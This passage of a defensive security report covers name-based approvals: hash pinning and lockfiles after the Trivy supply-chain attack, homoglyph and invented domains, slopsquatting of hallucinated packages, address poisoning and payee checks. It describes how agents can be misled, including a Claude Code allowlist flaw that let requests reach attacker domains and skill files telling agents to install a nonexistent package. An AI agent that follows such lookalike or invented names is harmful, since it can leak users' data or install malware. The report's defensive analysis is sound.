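Cloud storage has a related weakness. Companies keep files in *buckets*, storage areas that programs find by name, and Unit 42 points out that every bucket name in Google Cloud must be unique. Whoever holds a name therefore receives the requests sent to it. In *bucket squatting*, an attacker registers a name before the intended user does, so the name never pointed to the intended user's bucket. A bucket name becomes a stale handle when its owner deletes the bucket, the provider lets someone else take the name, and old programs still use it.

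### Pinning to a hash

The most direct remedy is to *pin* the approval by replacing a name that can be reassigned with a stable identity, such as a hash of the contents. Suppose a maintainer publishes a file containing only the word "hello" and tags it v2. On Monday, two teams read the file and approve it, one by its tag and the other by its hash. On Thursday, the maintainer changes the text to "hello world" and moves the tag to the new file. The table shows the first eight characters of each hash, computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

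| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the newest file | hello | hello world |
| Hash of the newest file | 2cf24dba… | b94d27b9… |
| What a request for v2 returns | hello | hello world |
| What a request for 2cf24dba… returns | hello | hello, or an error if no copy remains |

The team that approved the tag gets Thursday's file without notice. The team that approved the hash keeps Monday's file until it approves another. If $H$ is the hash function and $h$ the approved hash, the software accepts contents $c$ only when

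$$H(c) = h.$$

The check works for all three kinds of stale handle because it doesn't depend on who owns the name or where the label points. A stranger who takes over a Hugging Face account can recreate the model's address but can't make different contents match the old hash.

The protection a pin gives depends on how hard it is to make two different files with the same hash. Git usually uses an older hash function, SHA-1. GitHub notes that to defeat a pin, an attacker would have to find another valid Git object with the same hash. A commit's hash covers its files as well as its author, dates and message, so the copied details in the Trivy attack did not reproduce the original hashes.

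Few projects used this protection when the attacks began. *Pin GitHub Actions*, a survey of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred projects, found in June 2025, three months after the tj-actions attack, that only about 3 percent fully followed the advice to pin. Its chart leaves out the roughly 40 percent of projects that didn't use GitHub Actions. That August, GitHub (2025) gave administrators a setting that makes jobs fail if they use an unpinned component.

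### Names inside pinned files

A hash ensures that a file's text hasn't changed, but the names in that text can still come to refer to something else. Some Trivy users had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before April 9, 2025, and they received the safe code they had approved. That code fetched setup-trivy by tag, so during the four hours when setup-trivy's tags were malicious, it fetched the malicious version. Later commits of trivy-action did not have this problem.

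GitHub's newest remedy is a *lockfile*, a list of the exact commits that a project's jobs should use. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in October, explaining that tags can move after someone has reviewed a job. The lockfile covers the components a job names and any components they use in turn. Developers can still write readable tags, and GitHub runs the recorded commits even if the tags have moved. GitHub (2026) released the final version two weeks later and lets administrators make lockfiles compulsory.

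The lockfile also addresses reused names. *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか* (re_taro_, 2026) shows an entry with numeric identifiers for the component's owner and project next to the commit. Someone who registered an abandoned account name would have a new owner identifier.

### Safety and origin

Locking a component preserves a developer's earlier judgement of its code, whether or not that judgement was right. GitHub warns in both announcements that locking doesn't establish that a component is safe, and developers should review the code first. Someone who pinned trivy-action for the first time on the evening of March 19 could have pinned the malicious commit, and the hash would then have kept that commit in place.

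A hash also doesn't show where the contents came from. GitHub advises developers to check that a commit belongs to the component's own project and not to a *fork*, a copy that anyone can make and edit. The Trivy attacker exploited confusion of this kind to build the malicious release, changing a reference to a widely used GitHub component so that it specified an impostor commit by its hash. A reviewer who saw a long hash next to a familiar name could easily have mistaken it for good practice.

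Hashes are of little use for a remote service because the code runs on someone else's computer. The user's software can hash a remote tool's description and ask for approval again when the description changes, much as Cursor now does with its configuration entries. But the operator can still change what the tool does without changing its description, a problem covered below in the experiments on agents.

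### Releases that cannot change

A publisher can also protect its users by permanently fixing what a name refers to. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) describes an option that prevents anyone from changing a release's files, or moving or deleting its tag, after publication. Users get the benefit of a pin without handling hashes, but only for releases published after the publisher turns the option on.

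The one trivy-action tag that survived the attack, 0.35.0, was an immutable release, but that may not be why it survived. Aqua credits immutability in one part of its account. In another, it says that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attacker based the malicious versions, and that replacing it might have drawn attention to the latest release. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* argues from the tag's survival that the attacker's stolen credentials would have been useless if every tag had been immutable, but the survival doesn't support that conclusion if the attacker never tried to move the tag.

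The stolen credentials would also have kept some value, because immutability can't prevent an attacker from publishing a release under a new version number. The attacker did this with version 0.69.4 of the scanner, and users who asked for the latest version during those three hours received it.

Immutability even made the repair harder. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the malicious tags. Aqua suspects that the attacker moved the tags and then published immutable releases from them, which locked the malicious versions in place. The maintainers deleted the tags but could not reuse their names, so they republished the original versions with a "v" in front of each number. Users of the old names had to edit their jobs. Aqua concluded that people should not rely on the badge alone, because it shows only that a release can no longer change, and a release can already be malicious when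 it is locked.

### Signatures

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a file, and a public log can show when. Trivy 0.69.2 came out before the project turned on immutable releases, but it could be checked this way. Its signatures date from March 1, more than two weeks before the attack.

The date matters in that check. The attacker's release went through the project's own publishing system, and the advisory's list of malicious packages includes an item labelled as the signature for 0.69.4. The system may therefore have signed the malicious version as it would a genuine one. If so, a user who checked only for Aqua's signature would have accepted it.

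Signatures are more useful than hashes when the contents are supposed to change. A user can approve everything one publisher signs, and updates then need no further approval. A stranger who registers the publisher's abandoned account name fails the check because they don't have the key. But the approval also covers anything the publisher later chooses to sign, and anything signed by someone who gains control of the publisher's signing system.

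### Retiring old names

Sites could refuse to give a deleted account's name to anyone else. Old references would then fail instead of leading to a stranger's object. This would disadvantage newcomers who want the name and owners who delete an account by mistake.

After Saraf and Balassiano reported their findings in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocking their deployment. This protects Google's customers, though they can still be exposed for up to a day between scans, but it doesn't protect projects that fetch models directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano said in September 2025 that the general risk remained. They advise developers to pin models to a commit, keep copies of important models in storage they control, and search their own code for names that a stranger could claim.

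### The cost of an old pin

A pinned component stays the same when its maintainers fix a security flaw. Trivy users with pins from before April 2025, for example, had protected themselves against moved tags but missed a later improvement that would have kept out the malicious installer. Pinning can also hide the need for an update. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, alerts developers to vulnerable components referenced by version number but, according to GitHub's security guidance, not to those pinned to a hash.

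The developer songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応*, therefore considers locking incomplete without regular updates. Dependabot can automate much of the updating. When it proposes a new version of a component, it also updates the lockfile, so a developer can review both changes together. In effect, the changed component needs approval again, as a changed MCP server does in Cursor. The review offers little protection if the developer accepts the update without reading the new code.

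Dependabot now also waits three days by default before it proposes a new version, in case someone finds a problem with it. The malicious Trivy release was public for about three hours, so a three-day wait would have been more than enough. But the delay keeps users on the old version three days longer, and it works only if someone examines the new version in the meantime, as StepSecurity did when it noticed strange traffic from tj-actions.

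## Measurements of lookalike and invented web addresses

A hash can pin a software component, but it is useless for most websites because their pages keep changing. Permission to visit a site is usually based on its *domain name*, the part of a web address that identifies the site. The person or program that gives permission has to read that name correctly.

### How to read a domain name

A domain name is a series of labels separated by dots, and its ownership is read from right to left. In "docs.example.com", the last label, "com", is the top-level domain. Whoever registers "example" under it controls "example.com" and every name formed by adding labels to its left. The owner chose "docs" and could have used another company's name instead, because the registry does not control those added labels. The *registrable domain*, here "example.com", shows ownership. It usually has two labels, but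 it has three under endings such as "co.uk".

Domain names could once contain only the letters A to Z, digits and a few other characters. To support other writing systems without replacing the lookup system, software uses a code named *Punycode* to translate each label containing characters outside this set into characters within it. *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, from the documentation of Chromium, the project behind the browser, gives the example of "öbb", which becomes "xn--bb-eka", where the prefix "xn--" marks an encoded label.

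### Four kinds of lookalike

The table lists four ways to imitate a trusted domain. The last column shows whether the Unicode standard's method for comparing names by appearance would flag the imitation.

| Kind | What the attacker controls | Flagged by the Unicode method? |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | A domain that looks the same but contains characters with different codes | Usually |
| Misspelling | A domain with a missing, extra or wrong letter | Only if the altered letters look alike |
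| Added words | A domain that combines the trusted name with another word | No |
| Trusted name in the wrong part | An unrelated domain, with the trusted name among the labels to its left | No |

A web address can contain a trusted name, correctly spelled and with no lookalike characters, in a part that doesn't show who owns the address. To spot this, a reader has to know which part shows ownership.

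### Comparing names by appearance

The Unicode method comes from Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard also known as UTS #39. It reduces each string of characters to a *skeleton*. Two strings $X$ and $Y$ are confusable when their skeletons match:

$$X \cong Y \iff \mathrm{skeleton}(X) = \mathrm{skeleton}(Y).$$

To compute a skeleton, software first puts the characters in the order they would appear on screen, which matters when a string contains Hebrew or Arabic. It then splits each accented letter into a letter and an accent, and removes normally invisible characters. Next it replaces each remaining character with its *prototype*, a stand-in for everything that looks like it, and repeats the splitting step. For example, the prototype of "œ" is "o" followed by "e", so the French word "œuf" and the spelling "oeuf" have the same skeleton and count as confusable.

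The method classifies two strings as matching or not, and it sometimes matches strings that most people could tell apart. If $X$ matches $Y$ and $Y$ matches $Z$, then $X$ must match $Z$, even if $X$ and $Z look different. The method treats "i" with and without its dot as one shape, because the two look identical once they carry an accent. A graded measure of closeness would be more precise, but the Unicode Consortium chose the yes-or-no test because it needs much less computation and data.

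The standard also sorts confusable pairs by *script*, a writing system such as Latin or Cyrillic. The hardest to handle are *whole-script confusables*, in which each string uses a single script but the two have no script in common. A word written entirely in Cyrillic can look like an English word without the mix of scripts that would raise suspicion, and it may be legitimate. The standard's example is a Cyrillic lookalike of the English word "circle", which would be normal in a domain with a Cyrillic ending but suspect in one that ends in "com".

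### What browsers show

Chrome decides for each label whether to show the readable form or Punycode. It shows Punycode if the label contains invisible characters, combines digits from different numbering systems, or mixes Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters with one another. Chrome allows unaccented Latin letters next to Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. It also shows Punycode if the registrable part of a name, with its accents removed, has the same skeleton as one of the most popular domains. Firefox uses a similar strategy, according to Chromium.

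Developers added some of these rules after researchers got past the earlier ones. In 2017 a researcher registered a whole-script lookalike of Apple's domain that looked almost identical to the original in Chrome, Firefox and Opera. The browsers checked for names that mixed scripts, but this one used a single script. Google added a check for such names in Chrome 58, according to the technology magazine CIO. Three years later, University of Illinois researchers found that Chrome still showed some lookalikes in readable form, including imitations of US government and military domains, according to Mozilla's *Bug 1645958*.

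Punycode is also hard to read and doesn't explain the danger, so a user may return to the same site later, according to *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019).

Chrome's second defence is a full-page warning that blocks the visit until the user dismisses it. It appears when a domain's skeleton matches that of one of the 500 most popular domains or of a site the user has recently spent time on. A lookalike of a small supplier's payment page would trigger it only for people who have recently used that supplier's site.

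These rules protect someone looking at a browser window. An agent that shows an address in its own approval dialog doesn't protect the user this way unless its developers have built in similar checks.

### Exact comparison for permissions

Software that decides for itself whether to open an address doesn't have to judge appearances. Write $E(d)$ for the encoded form of a domain $d$, and let $A$ be an *allowlist*, a list of approved domains in encoded form. The software opens $d$ without asking only when

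$$E(d) \in A.$$

A homoglyph has a different character code from the letter it imitates, so the lookalike address has a different encoded form and fails the test, however convincing it looks. The other three kinds of lookalike also fail. Password managers use the same principle and fill in a password automatically only if the domain matches exactly.

When a domain is not on the list, the rule does not protect a user who mistakes its name in the dialog for a familiar one and approves it. The site the user has in mind is then not the one the name leads to, or $u \neq R(n, t_a)$ in the notation of the condition for a sound approval. If the user also chooses "always allow", the lookalike is added to the allowlist, and exact comparison lets it through from then on. The experiments on readers below address how often people make this mistake.

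Using skeletons to grant permission would be dangerous, because a program that accepted any domain whose skeleton matched an approved one would let in every homoglyph substitution the standard covers. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to use skeletons to normalise names, and says that software must recompute stored skeletons when it moves to a new version of Unicode. Skeletons are better suited to warnings. When an unlisted domain has the same skeleton as a listed one, the dialog can show both with a warning that they are different sites.

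### A check that read only the beginning

Claude Code can fetch web pages, and it may contact a list of trusted domains, such as documentation sites, without asking the user. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in how Claude Code checked addresses against this list. Versions before 1.0.111 tested only whether an address began with a trusted name. An attacker could register an unrelated domain, put a trusted name in front of it, and pass the test. Claude Code might then have sent requests, possibly including private data, to the attacker's site without the user's consent.

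The record, published on February 3, 2026, lists the flaw's severity as 7.1 out of 10. In its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-VHW5-3G5M-8GGF* (2026), Anthropic says that users with automatic updates already had the fix by then, and thanks an outside researcher for reporting the flaw. Neither record mentions an actual attack.

The MCP filesystem server had made the same kind of comparison with folder paths, but the mistake is worse with domains. A path begins with its most general part, so testing its first characters at least keeps a request near the permitted folder. In a domain name the most general part comes last, so the same test covers the labels that any owner can choose freely and ignores the ones that show ownership. The check should compare whole labels, starting from the right.

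Even a correct match identifies only the site, and many sites host pages written by strangers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reports that, until version 2.1.163, Claude Code automatically approved every page on Hugging Face, including those an attacker controlled.

### Counts of registered lookalikes

Researchers have known about homoglyph domains since at least 2002, when Gabrilovich and Gontmakher registered one using two Russian letters. Few people used non-Latin domains then. Suzuki and colleagues cite estimates that the number of non-Latin domains grew from 2 million in 2009 to 7.5 million in December 2017.

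The number of domains counted as lookalikes depends partly on the list of homoglyphs used. People compiled Unicode's list by hand. Suzuki and colleagues built a larger one automatically by drawing characters in a single font and comparing the images. Of the 123,006 characters then permitted in domain names, Unicode's list covered 980, while the automatic method found 12,686 with at least one lookalike. Their program then compared non-Latin domains with popular ones, letter by letter. A study that used only Unicode's list would have missed any lookalike domain that depended on characters outside that list.

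*Influences of Human Demographics, Brand Familiarity and Security Backgrounds on Homograph Recognition* (2019) summarises two earlier surveys. Baojun Liu and colleagues examined 1.4 million registered non-Latin domains and found that 1,516, or about one in a thousand, closely resembled the domains of well-known brands. Pieter Agten and colleagues tracked misspellings of the 500 most popular websites for seven months and found that 95 percent of the sites were targets. These figures don't show which technique is more common, because the first is a share of registered domains and the second is a share of targeted sites. The surveys do show that attackers don't need unusual characters to imitate a large site.

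These surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they predate today's agents and some of today's browser rules. A registration is also weak evidence of an attack, since companies register lookalikes of their own domains so that no one else can. The Chromium project publishes instructions for how these companies can avoid triggering Chrome's warning.

### Browsers and models in 2026

*BEYONDGLYPH*, a more recent poster by Miao, Li and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested the latest versions of browsers and language models against several new kinds of lookalike domain. They counted a product as vulnerable if it opened a malicious domain, or retrieved its content, without an explicit security warning. All 26 browsers and all 13 models with web retrieval were vulnerable to at least one kind.

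A product that failed once counts the same as one that failed every time, so the result shows that no product had a complete defence, but not how weak each defence was. The test of the models showed that their retrieval software would fetch a page from a lookalike domain, but it didn't measure how often a model would choose such a domain over the real one. Experiments described later address that question. Miao and colleagues recommend putting the check in the software that fetches pages instead of retraining the models. That software handles the characters' codes, so it can compare them exactly.

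### Domains that models invent

Language models sometimes produce plausible web addresses that nobody has registered. An attacker who registers one receives the visitors that models send there, without having to imitate an existing address. In the earlier notation, $R(n, t)$ is undefined until somebody registers the name $n$, and the new owner then chooses its value. Bucket squatting works the same way.

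Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published a large study of such domains in 2026. The group collected information about the products and websites of 913 brands and used it to generate 685,339 prompts. A typical prompt asked for the address of a particular service, such as a brand's billing page. The group gave the prompts to two models at three settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. The answers contained 2.1 million different addresses. Unit 42 checked which of them led anywhere and estimated that the rest contained about 250,000 domains that anyone could register.

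That estimate is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. About 809,000 addresses, or 37 percent, led nowhere. Half of these were invented pages on real domains, and another 39.5 percent were invented subdomains, which are labels added to the left of a real domain. Outsiders can't normally register either. Only 10.8 percent, or about 87,630 addresses, used a registrable domain that no one had registered. Each address contains one registrable domain, so these addresses can't account for 250,000 domains. If the breakdown is right, attackers could register at most about a third of the estimated number.

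The counts are also a poor guide to everyday use because Unit 42 wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise in a question. Both models were small, inexpensive versions released in April and June 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. One model produced addresses that led nowhere 44.6 percent of the time, and the other 27.5 percent. The share was still 34.6 percent at the lowest temperature, the setting with the least randomness.

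Unit 42 also has a commercial interest in the result. Its article presents monitoring of invented domains as the only defence that deals with the problem "at its root", and ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that offer protection.

In the study, the models and criminals came up with six of the same domains. Unit 42 recorded five of them between 23 and 51 days before they were registered or, in one case, re-registered. One site imitated a postal service's online marketplace to steal payment details, and another offered a malicious Android app. Files the attacker left behind show that an AI coding assistant helped build the marketplace site. Unit 42 concludes that its own system and the attacker both got that domain from a model's predictions.

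The files show how the attacker wrote the site, but not how the attacker chose its name. Several of the six domains combine a brand with an ordinary word, which is a natural choice for a criminal working without a model. The sixth case supports this explanation. An attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on April 1, 2025, before one of the two models had been released, and the models produced the same name 11 months later. People and models can evidently arrive at the same obvious name independently. None of the six cases includes an identified victim who reached the site because a model recommended it.

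### Invented package names

Research on *packages* is a useful comparison. Packages are ready-made software components that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register a package under that name and wait for people to install it. This attack is called *slopsquatting*.

The standard measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!*, a peer-reviewed study by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked whether each package named in the code existed. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open-source models didn't exist. The study found 205,474 different invented names. Some of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers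 ask for help, and models wrote the others. The researchers wanted the prompts to represent ordinary programming requests, whereas Unit 42 set out to provoke mistakes.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, released up to March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned were invented. The one open model, from DeepSeek, was now no worse than the commercial ones. All five models invented the same 104 names. By Churilov's counts, these are less than 5 percent of the 2,282 invented names but account for about 42 percent of the times a model mentioned an invented name. An attacker could therefore concentrate on a few names, although the registries already block some of them.

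Small decisions about counting can considerably change the measured rate of invented packages. Churilov's first results were about a quarter higher than the later ones, partly because they counted correct code that used packages whose names in code differ from their installation names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models. Counting components built into Python as invented packages raised the figure to 32.3 percent.

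Prompt wording matters even more. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages in 0 to 10 percent of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73 percent of tasks designed to provoke such inventions. If prompt wording affects invented addresses in the same way, it could explain most of the gap between Unit 42's 37 percent and the 3.6 to 5.0 percent for packages.

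Checking that a name exists before using it only catches names that nobody has registered, which can't do much harm. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the check fails once an attacker has registered the name. The same applies to domains. An existence check therefore also needs some evidence about who owns the name, or a list of approved names.

### From opportunity to harm

For an invented name to cause harm, four things have to happen. A model invents the name ($I$), an attacker holds it ($A$), an agent or person follows it ($F$), and the result is harmful ($H$):

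$$P(\text{harm}) = P(I)\,P(A \mid I)\,P(F \mid I, A)\,P(H \mid I, A, F).$$

The large counts concern $P(I)$. They show that attackers have plenty of names to choose from at little cost, but not how often an agent at work would use one. Churilov and Unit 42 both collected names from the models' written answers, and Churilov notes that an agent able to look things up might avoid the error altogether.

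Churilov provides some evidence on $P(A \mid I)$. A check of the registries about six months after the models had produced the names found that someone had registered 25 of the 2,282, or about 1 percent. At least one of the 25 had contained malware. Most of the others were published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, and researchers also reserve names to protect people. A list of the 104 names that all five models invented had been accidentally public for most of that time, but only one of them was registered, for an empty package. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

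The 1 percent is a share of names, but the formula requires a share of uses. If attackers register the names that models invent most often, the risk per use could be much higher than 1 percent. It could also be lower, since almost none of the names that all five models invent had been registered.

Download counts give a rough idea of whether anyone acts on an invented name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that, in an early experiment, Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. The total doesn't separate downloads by people, agents and automatic scanners.

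A case from January 2026 involves agents more directly. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced an invented package name to a set of *skill files*, written instructions that agents load and follow. A model had written the files, and someone had published 47 of them at once, apparently without review. Other developers copied them until 237 projects on GitHub contained instructions for agents to install the nonexistent package. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

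The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to scanners and other automatic copying, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen believes the later downloads came from agents following the instructions. That is plausible because an unused package normally has no downloads after its first day, but five days of totals can't rule out people following the same instructions by hand. The installer asks for approval before it downloads a new package, but the prompt shows the package's name, which would have been the same whether Eriksen or an attacker owned it.

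## Evidence from payments sent to lookalike recipients

Payments provide the best records of approvals that sent something to the wrong recipient, because each mistake has an amount and some payment systems publish every transfer. The findings concern people and their payment software, not AI agents. An agent making payments would face the same lookalikes but might make different mistakes. The experiments described later cover how agents choose between similar contacts.

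### Address poisoning

A blockchain is a shared public ledger of payments. On Ethereum, one of the largest, each account has an address made up of 40 characters, which can be digits or letters from a to f. Hardly anyone can remember such an address, so people copy it from their list of past transactions. Most *wallets*, the programs people use to hold and send digital money, show only the first and last few characters of each address.

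In *address poisoning*, an attacker watches the ledger for a payment, obtains an address that resembles the payee's, and makes it appear in the payer's history, usually through a transfer of little or no value. The attacker doesn't have to contact the payer or break into anything. When the payer next pays the same person and copies the address from the history, they may copy the attacker's instead and send a payment that nobody can reverse.

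An Ethereum address is close to a stable identity because it derives from a secret key and no administrator can assign it to someone else. The money therefore goes to exactly the address the victim approved. But the victim can still approve the wrong address by mistaking it for the intended one, as with a lookalike domain.

### A two-year count

In the peer-reviewed study *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) searched transfers from July 2022 to June 2024 on Ethereum and on Binance Smart Chain (BSC), a cheaper network with the same kind of address. They started with ordinary payments in the main *stablecoins*, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They then searched the 20 minutes after each payment for transfers linking the payer to a second address that matched the payee's in at least the first three and last four characters. They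 counted an attack as successful only if the victim paid the real payee, the lookalike then appeared in the victim's history, and the victim then sent real money to the lookalike.

| | Ethereum | BSC |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Addresses targeted | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Payments to lookalikes | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Addresses that made those payments | 1,502 | 4,004 |
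| Total sent | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median payment | $2,160 | $85 |

The combined loss was at least $83.8 million. The study's headline figure of 17 million victims refers to targeted addresses, nearly all of which lost nothing.

CyLab (2026), the security institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the researchers work, puts the success rate at roughly one attempt in 10,000, which is the rate on Ethereum alone. The study's totals for both networks together give about one in 41,000. Neither rate measures the risk to a user, because attackers target the same addresses repeatedly. On Ethereum, about one in 900 targeted addresses sent money to a lookalike during the two years.

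Such low rates were still profitable because an attempt cost about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on BSC. The most successful group spent $2.7 million on transfers and fees and received $29 million. Attackers also chose their targets, making more attempts on addresses that made more payments (a rank correlation of 0.7). Targets tended to hold more money than ordinary users. An agent that paid suppliers all day from one public address would fit this profile.

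A few large payments dominate the losses. The average payment on Ethereum was $45,653, about 21 times the median, and the largest was $20 million. The token's issuer froze the attacker's address within an hour of that payment, but the total counts everything victims sent, even if attackers did not keep it. The total also leaves out payments in tokens other than the main stablecoins. In May 2024 someone sent about $68 million in another token to a lookalike address. Tsuchiya and colleagues recorded the attempt but not the loss, and they cite a news report that the thief returned the money.

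The counts look reliable. On a separate collection of addresses, the detection program found 5,681 of 5,845 known lookalikes and flagged none of the 1,154 legitimate addresses. Two of the researchers also checked the 30 largest payments on each network by hand and found no errors.

In the same data, Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 payments, worth $5.5 million, that they attribute to slips such as typing errors. In these cases the wrong address shared more than 20 characters with the right one, too many for an attacker to have matched, and nobody moved the money afterward. Losses from attacks were roughly 15 times as large. The true ratio may be lower, since this test would miss any slip that changed more of the address.

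### Newer figures

*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,209 payments to lookalikes between November 2022 and May 2025, worth about $166 million. The dollar total is twice the earlier one for Ethereum, but it covers a longer period and includes ether and 100 tokens instead of a few stablecoins. It also appears to include the large payment of May 2024, which the paper uses as its first example and values at $70 million. Without that payment, losses average about $3.2 million a month, compared with $3.3 million in the earlier study, so the higher total is not evidence that losses grew.

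Attempts increased after an upgrade on December 3, 2025 made Ethereum cheaper to use. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* reports that transfers of less than one cent in USDT, the largest stablecoin, rose from 4.2 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 29.9 million in the 90 days after. Etherscan, which runs a website for searching the ledger, cautions that some tiny transfers are legitimate but considers a large portion of them likely to be poisoning. According to Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge*, stablecoin transfers of this kind rose from 3–5 percent of all Ethereum transactions to 10–15 percent.

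These figures count attempts, and losses depend heavily on rare large mistakes. On December 19, 2025, CyLab's monitoring system detected one payment of $50 million to a lookalike recipient, more than half the total losses the two-year study had found across both networks.

### Why the first and last characters mislead

Suppose a user compares the first four and last four characters of an address with the ones they remember. Each character has 16 possible values, so an unrelated address would pass this test by chance with probability

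$$16^{-8} \approx \frac{1}{4.3 \text{ billion}}.$$

The test therefore catches almost any accidental mix-up between two payees. But it ignores the other 32 characters, so the number of different addresses that pass is

$$16^{32} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}.$$

An attacker needs only one lookalike address and can search for it after seeing on the ledger which address the victim expects. Checking only part of an address can work well against random errors but fail against an attacker who knows which part people check.

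The mistake is also easy to repeat. Tsuchiya and colleagues describe a victim who sent almost $2 million to a lookalike address and then another $2 million within about two minutes. After the first payment, the victim's history listed the lookalike as an address they had actually paid.

Software can compare all 40 characters of an address, just as it can compare a web domain exactly with an allowlist. A wallet or an agent that checked every payment against a saved list of payees would reject every lookalike, provided the saved address was right. But a lookalike would pass the check if the agent had copied it from a poisoned history and then compared the payment with that same history.

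### What wallets warn about

In *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning*, Guan and Li (2025) tested 53 wallets by staging attacks on their own account. All 36 wallets that displayed the account's legitimate payments also displayed at least one kind of poisoning transfer. When Guan and Li tried to pay the lookalike address, only three of the 53 wallets gave a clear warning. The experiment tested software, so it doesn't show how often people would have made the payment or heeded a warning.

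Nicolas Christin, a co-author of the two-year study, told CyLab that a wallet filter that hides suspicious transfers has to be nearly perfect because users get angry when legitimate transactions disappear. A warning at the moment of payment avoids this problem because it leaves the transaction history intact. The wallet can compare the new recipient's address with those of the user's past payees and ask for confirmation if it is similar but not identical to one of them. *No Wallet for Old Tricks* describes defences for MetaMask, a widely used wallet, that use the user's own activity as well as shared lists of known bad addresses. These defences slowed the wallet by a negligible amount.

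Another remedy, suggested by Tsuchiya and colleagues, is to give addresses readable names, like internet domain names. They warn that attackers could still fool users by registering misspelled names or taking over expired ones.

### Checking the payee's name

A bank transfer also goes to a number that few people can recognise, but the bank knows who holds the account. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a common fraud in which criminals give the name of a payee the victim knows but replace the account number with their own. A name check compares the name the payer entered with the account holder's name.

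The United Kingdom launched its version, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. In the European Union, banks have had to offer Verification of Payee for euro transfers since October 9, 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank sends a query to the payee's bank, which returns one of four results. The payer gets the result before authorising the payment.

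Suppose a customer enters the name Anna Keller and an account number. The table shows what happens with four accounts, based on the description of the European system in the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025). It assumes that the bank treats a one-letter difference as a close match.

| Holder of the account | Result | What the payer is told |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | Match | The name and the account agree |
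| Anne Keller | Close match | The holder's name is Anne Keller |
| Peter Vogel | No match | The money might go to an account that Anna Keller doesn't hold |
| Not established | Verification not possible | The same warning as for no match |

The payer learns the account holder's name only after a close match, when the name may help them spot a typing error. If there is no match, they learn that something is wrong but not who would receive the money. They can still make the payment in either case.

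Write $m$ for the name the payer entered and $H(a)$ for the registered holder of account $a$. The check tests whether

$$m \approx H(R(n, t_a)),$$

where $n$ is the account number. This is a partial test of $u = R(n, t_a)$, the left-hand equality in the condition for a sound approval, because it compares the payee the customer has in mind with the holder of the account the number leads to. Victims of address poisoning have no such test, since an Ethereum address has no registered holder.

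The warning has to reach someone who knows which person the user meant. If a user approves a payment in a conversation with an agent and the agent then enters it on the bank's website, the bank's warning goes to the agent. The user may never learn that the result was only a close match.

### Results so far

Early figures from Europe show how often the check finds a mismatch. *Verification of payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, a report by Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, gives 60 percent full matches, 19 percent close matches and 14 percent no match, with no verification possible in the remaining 7 percent. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that full and partial matches in France made up 80 percent of 180 million transactions in the first month, compared with 79 percent in Luxembourg.

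Fraud can't explain most of these mismatches. Suppose one payment in 1,000 in Luxembourg was a fraud with a swapped account number, and the check caught every one. Out of 1,000 payments, only one of the 140 that would return no match would be a fraud, so more than 99 percent of the warnings would have another cause. Some would still be useful because the payer had mistyped the account number. Others would be false alarms, for instance when a business's trading name differs from the name on its account.

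Payers mostly seem to complete their transfers after a warning. Natixis, a French bank, says warnings had a roughly neutral effect on the number of transfers, despite concern that customers would abandon payments. If so, most people who received a warning either corrected the details or paid anyway. The number of transfers doesn't show how many of those who paid anyway were right to ignore a false alarm and how many sent money to the wrong recipient. Frequent false alarms may also teach people to dismiss warnings, as with approval fatigue among users of coding assistants.

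Some people do act on the warnings. In a survey for Latvijas Banka in February 2026, 68 percent of Latvia's population had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That is about a third of the population after less than five months. Far fewer people are likely to have met a fraudster in that time, so most of the transfers they stopped were presumably honest mistakes.

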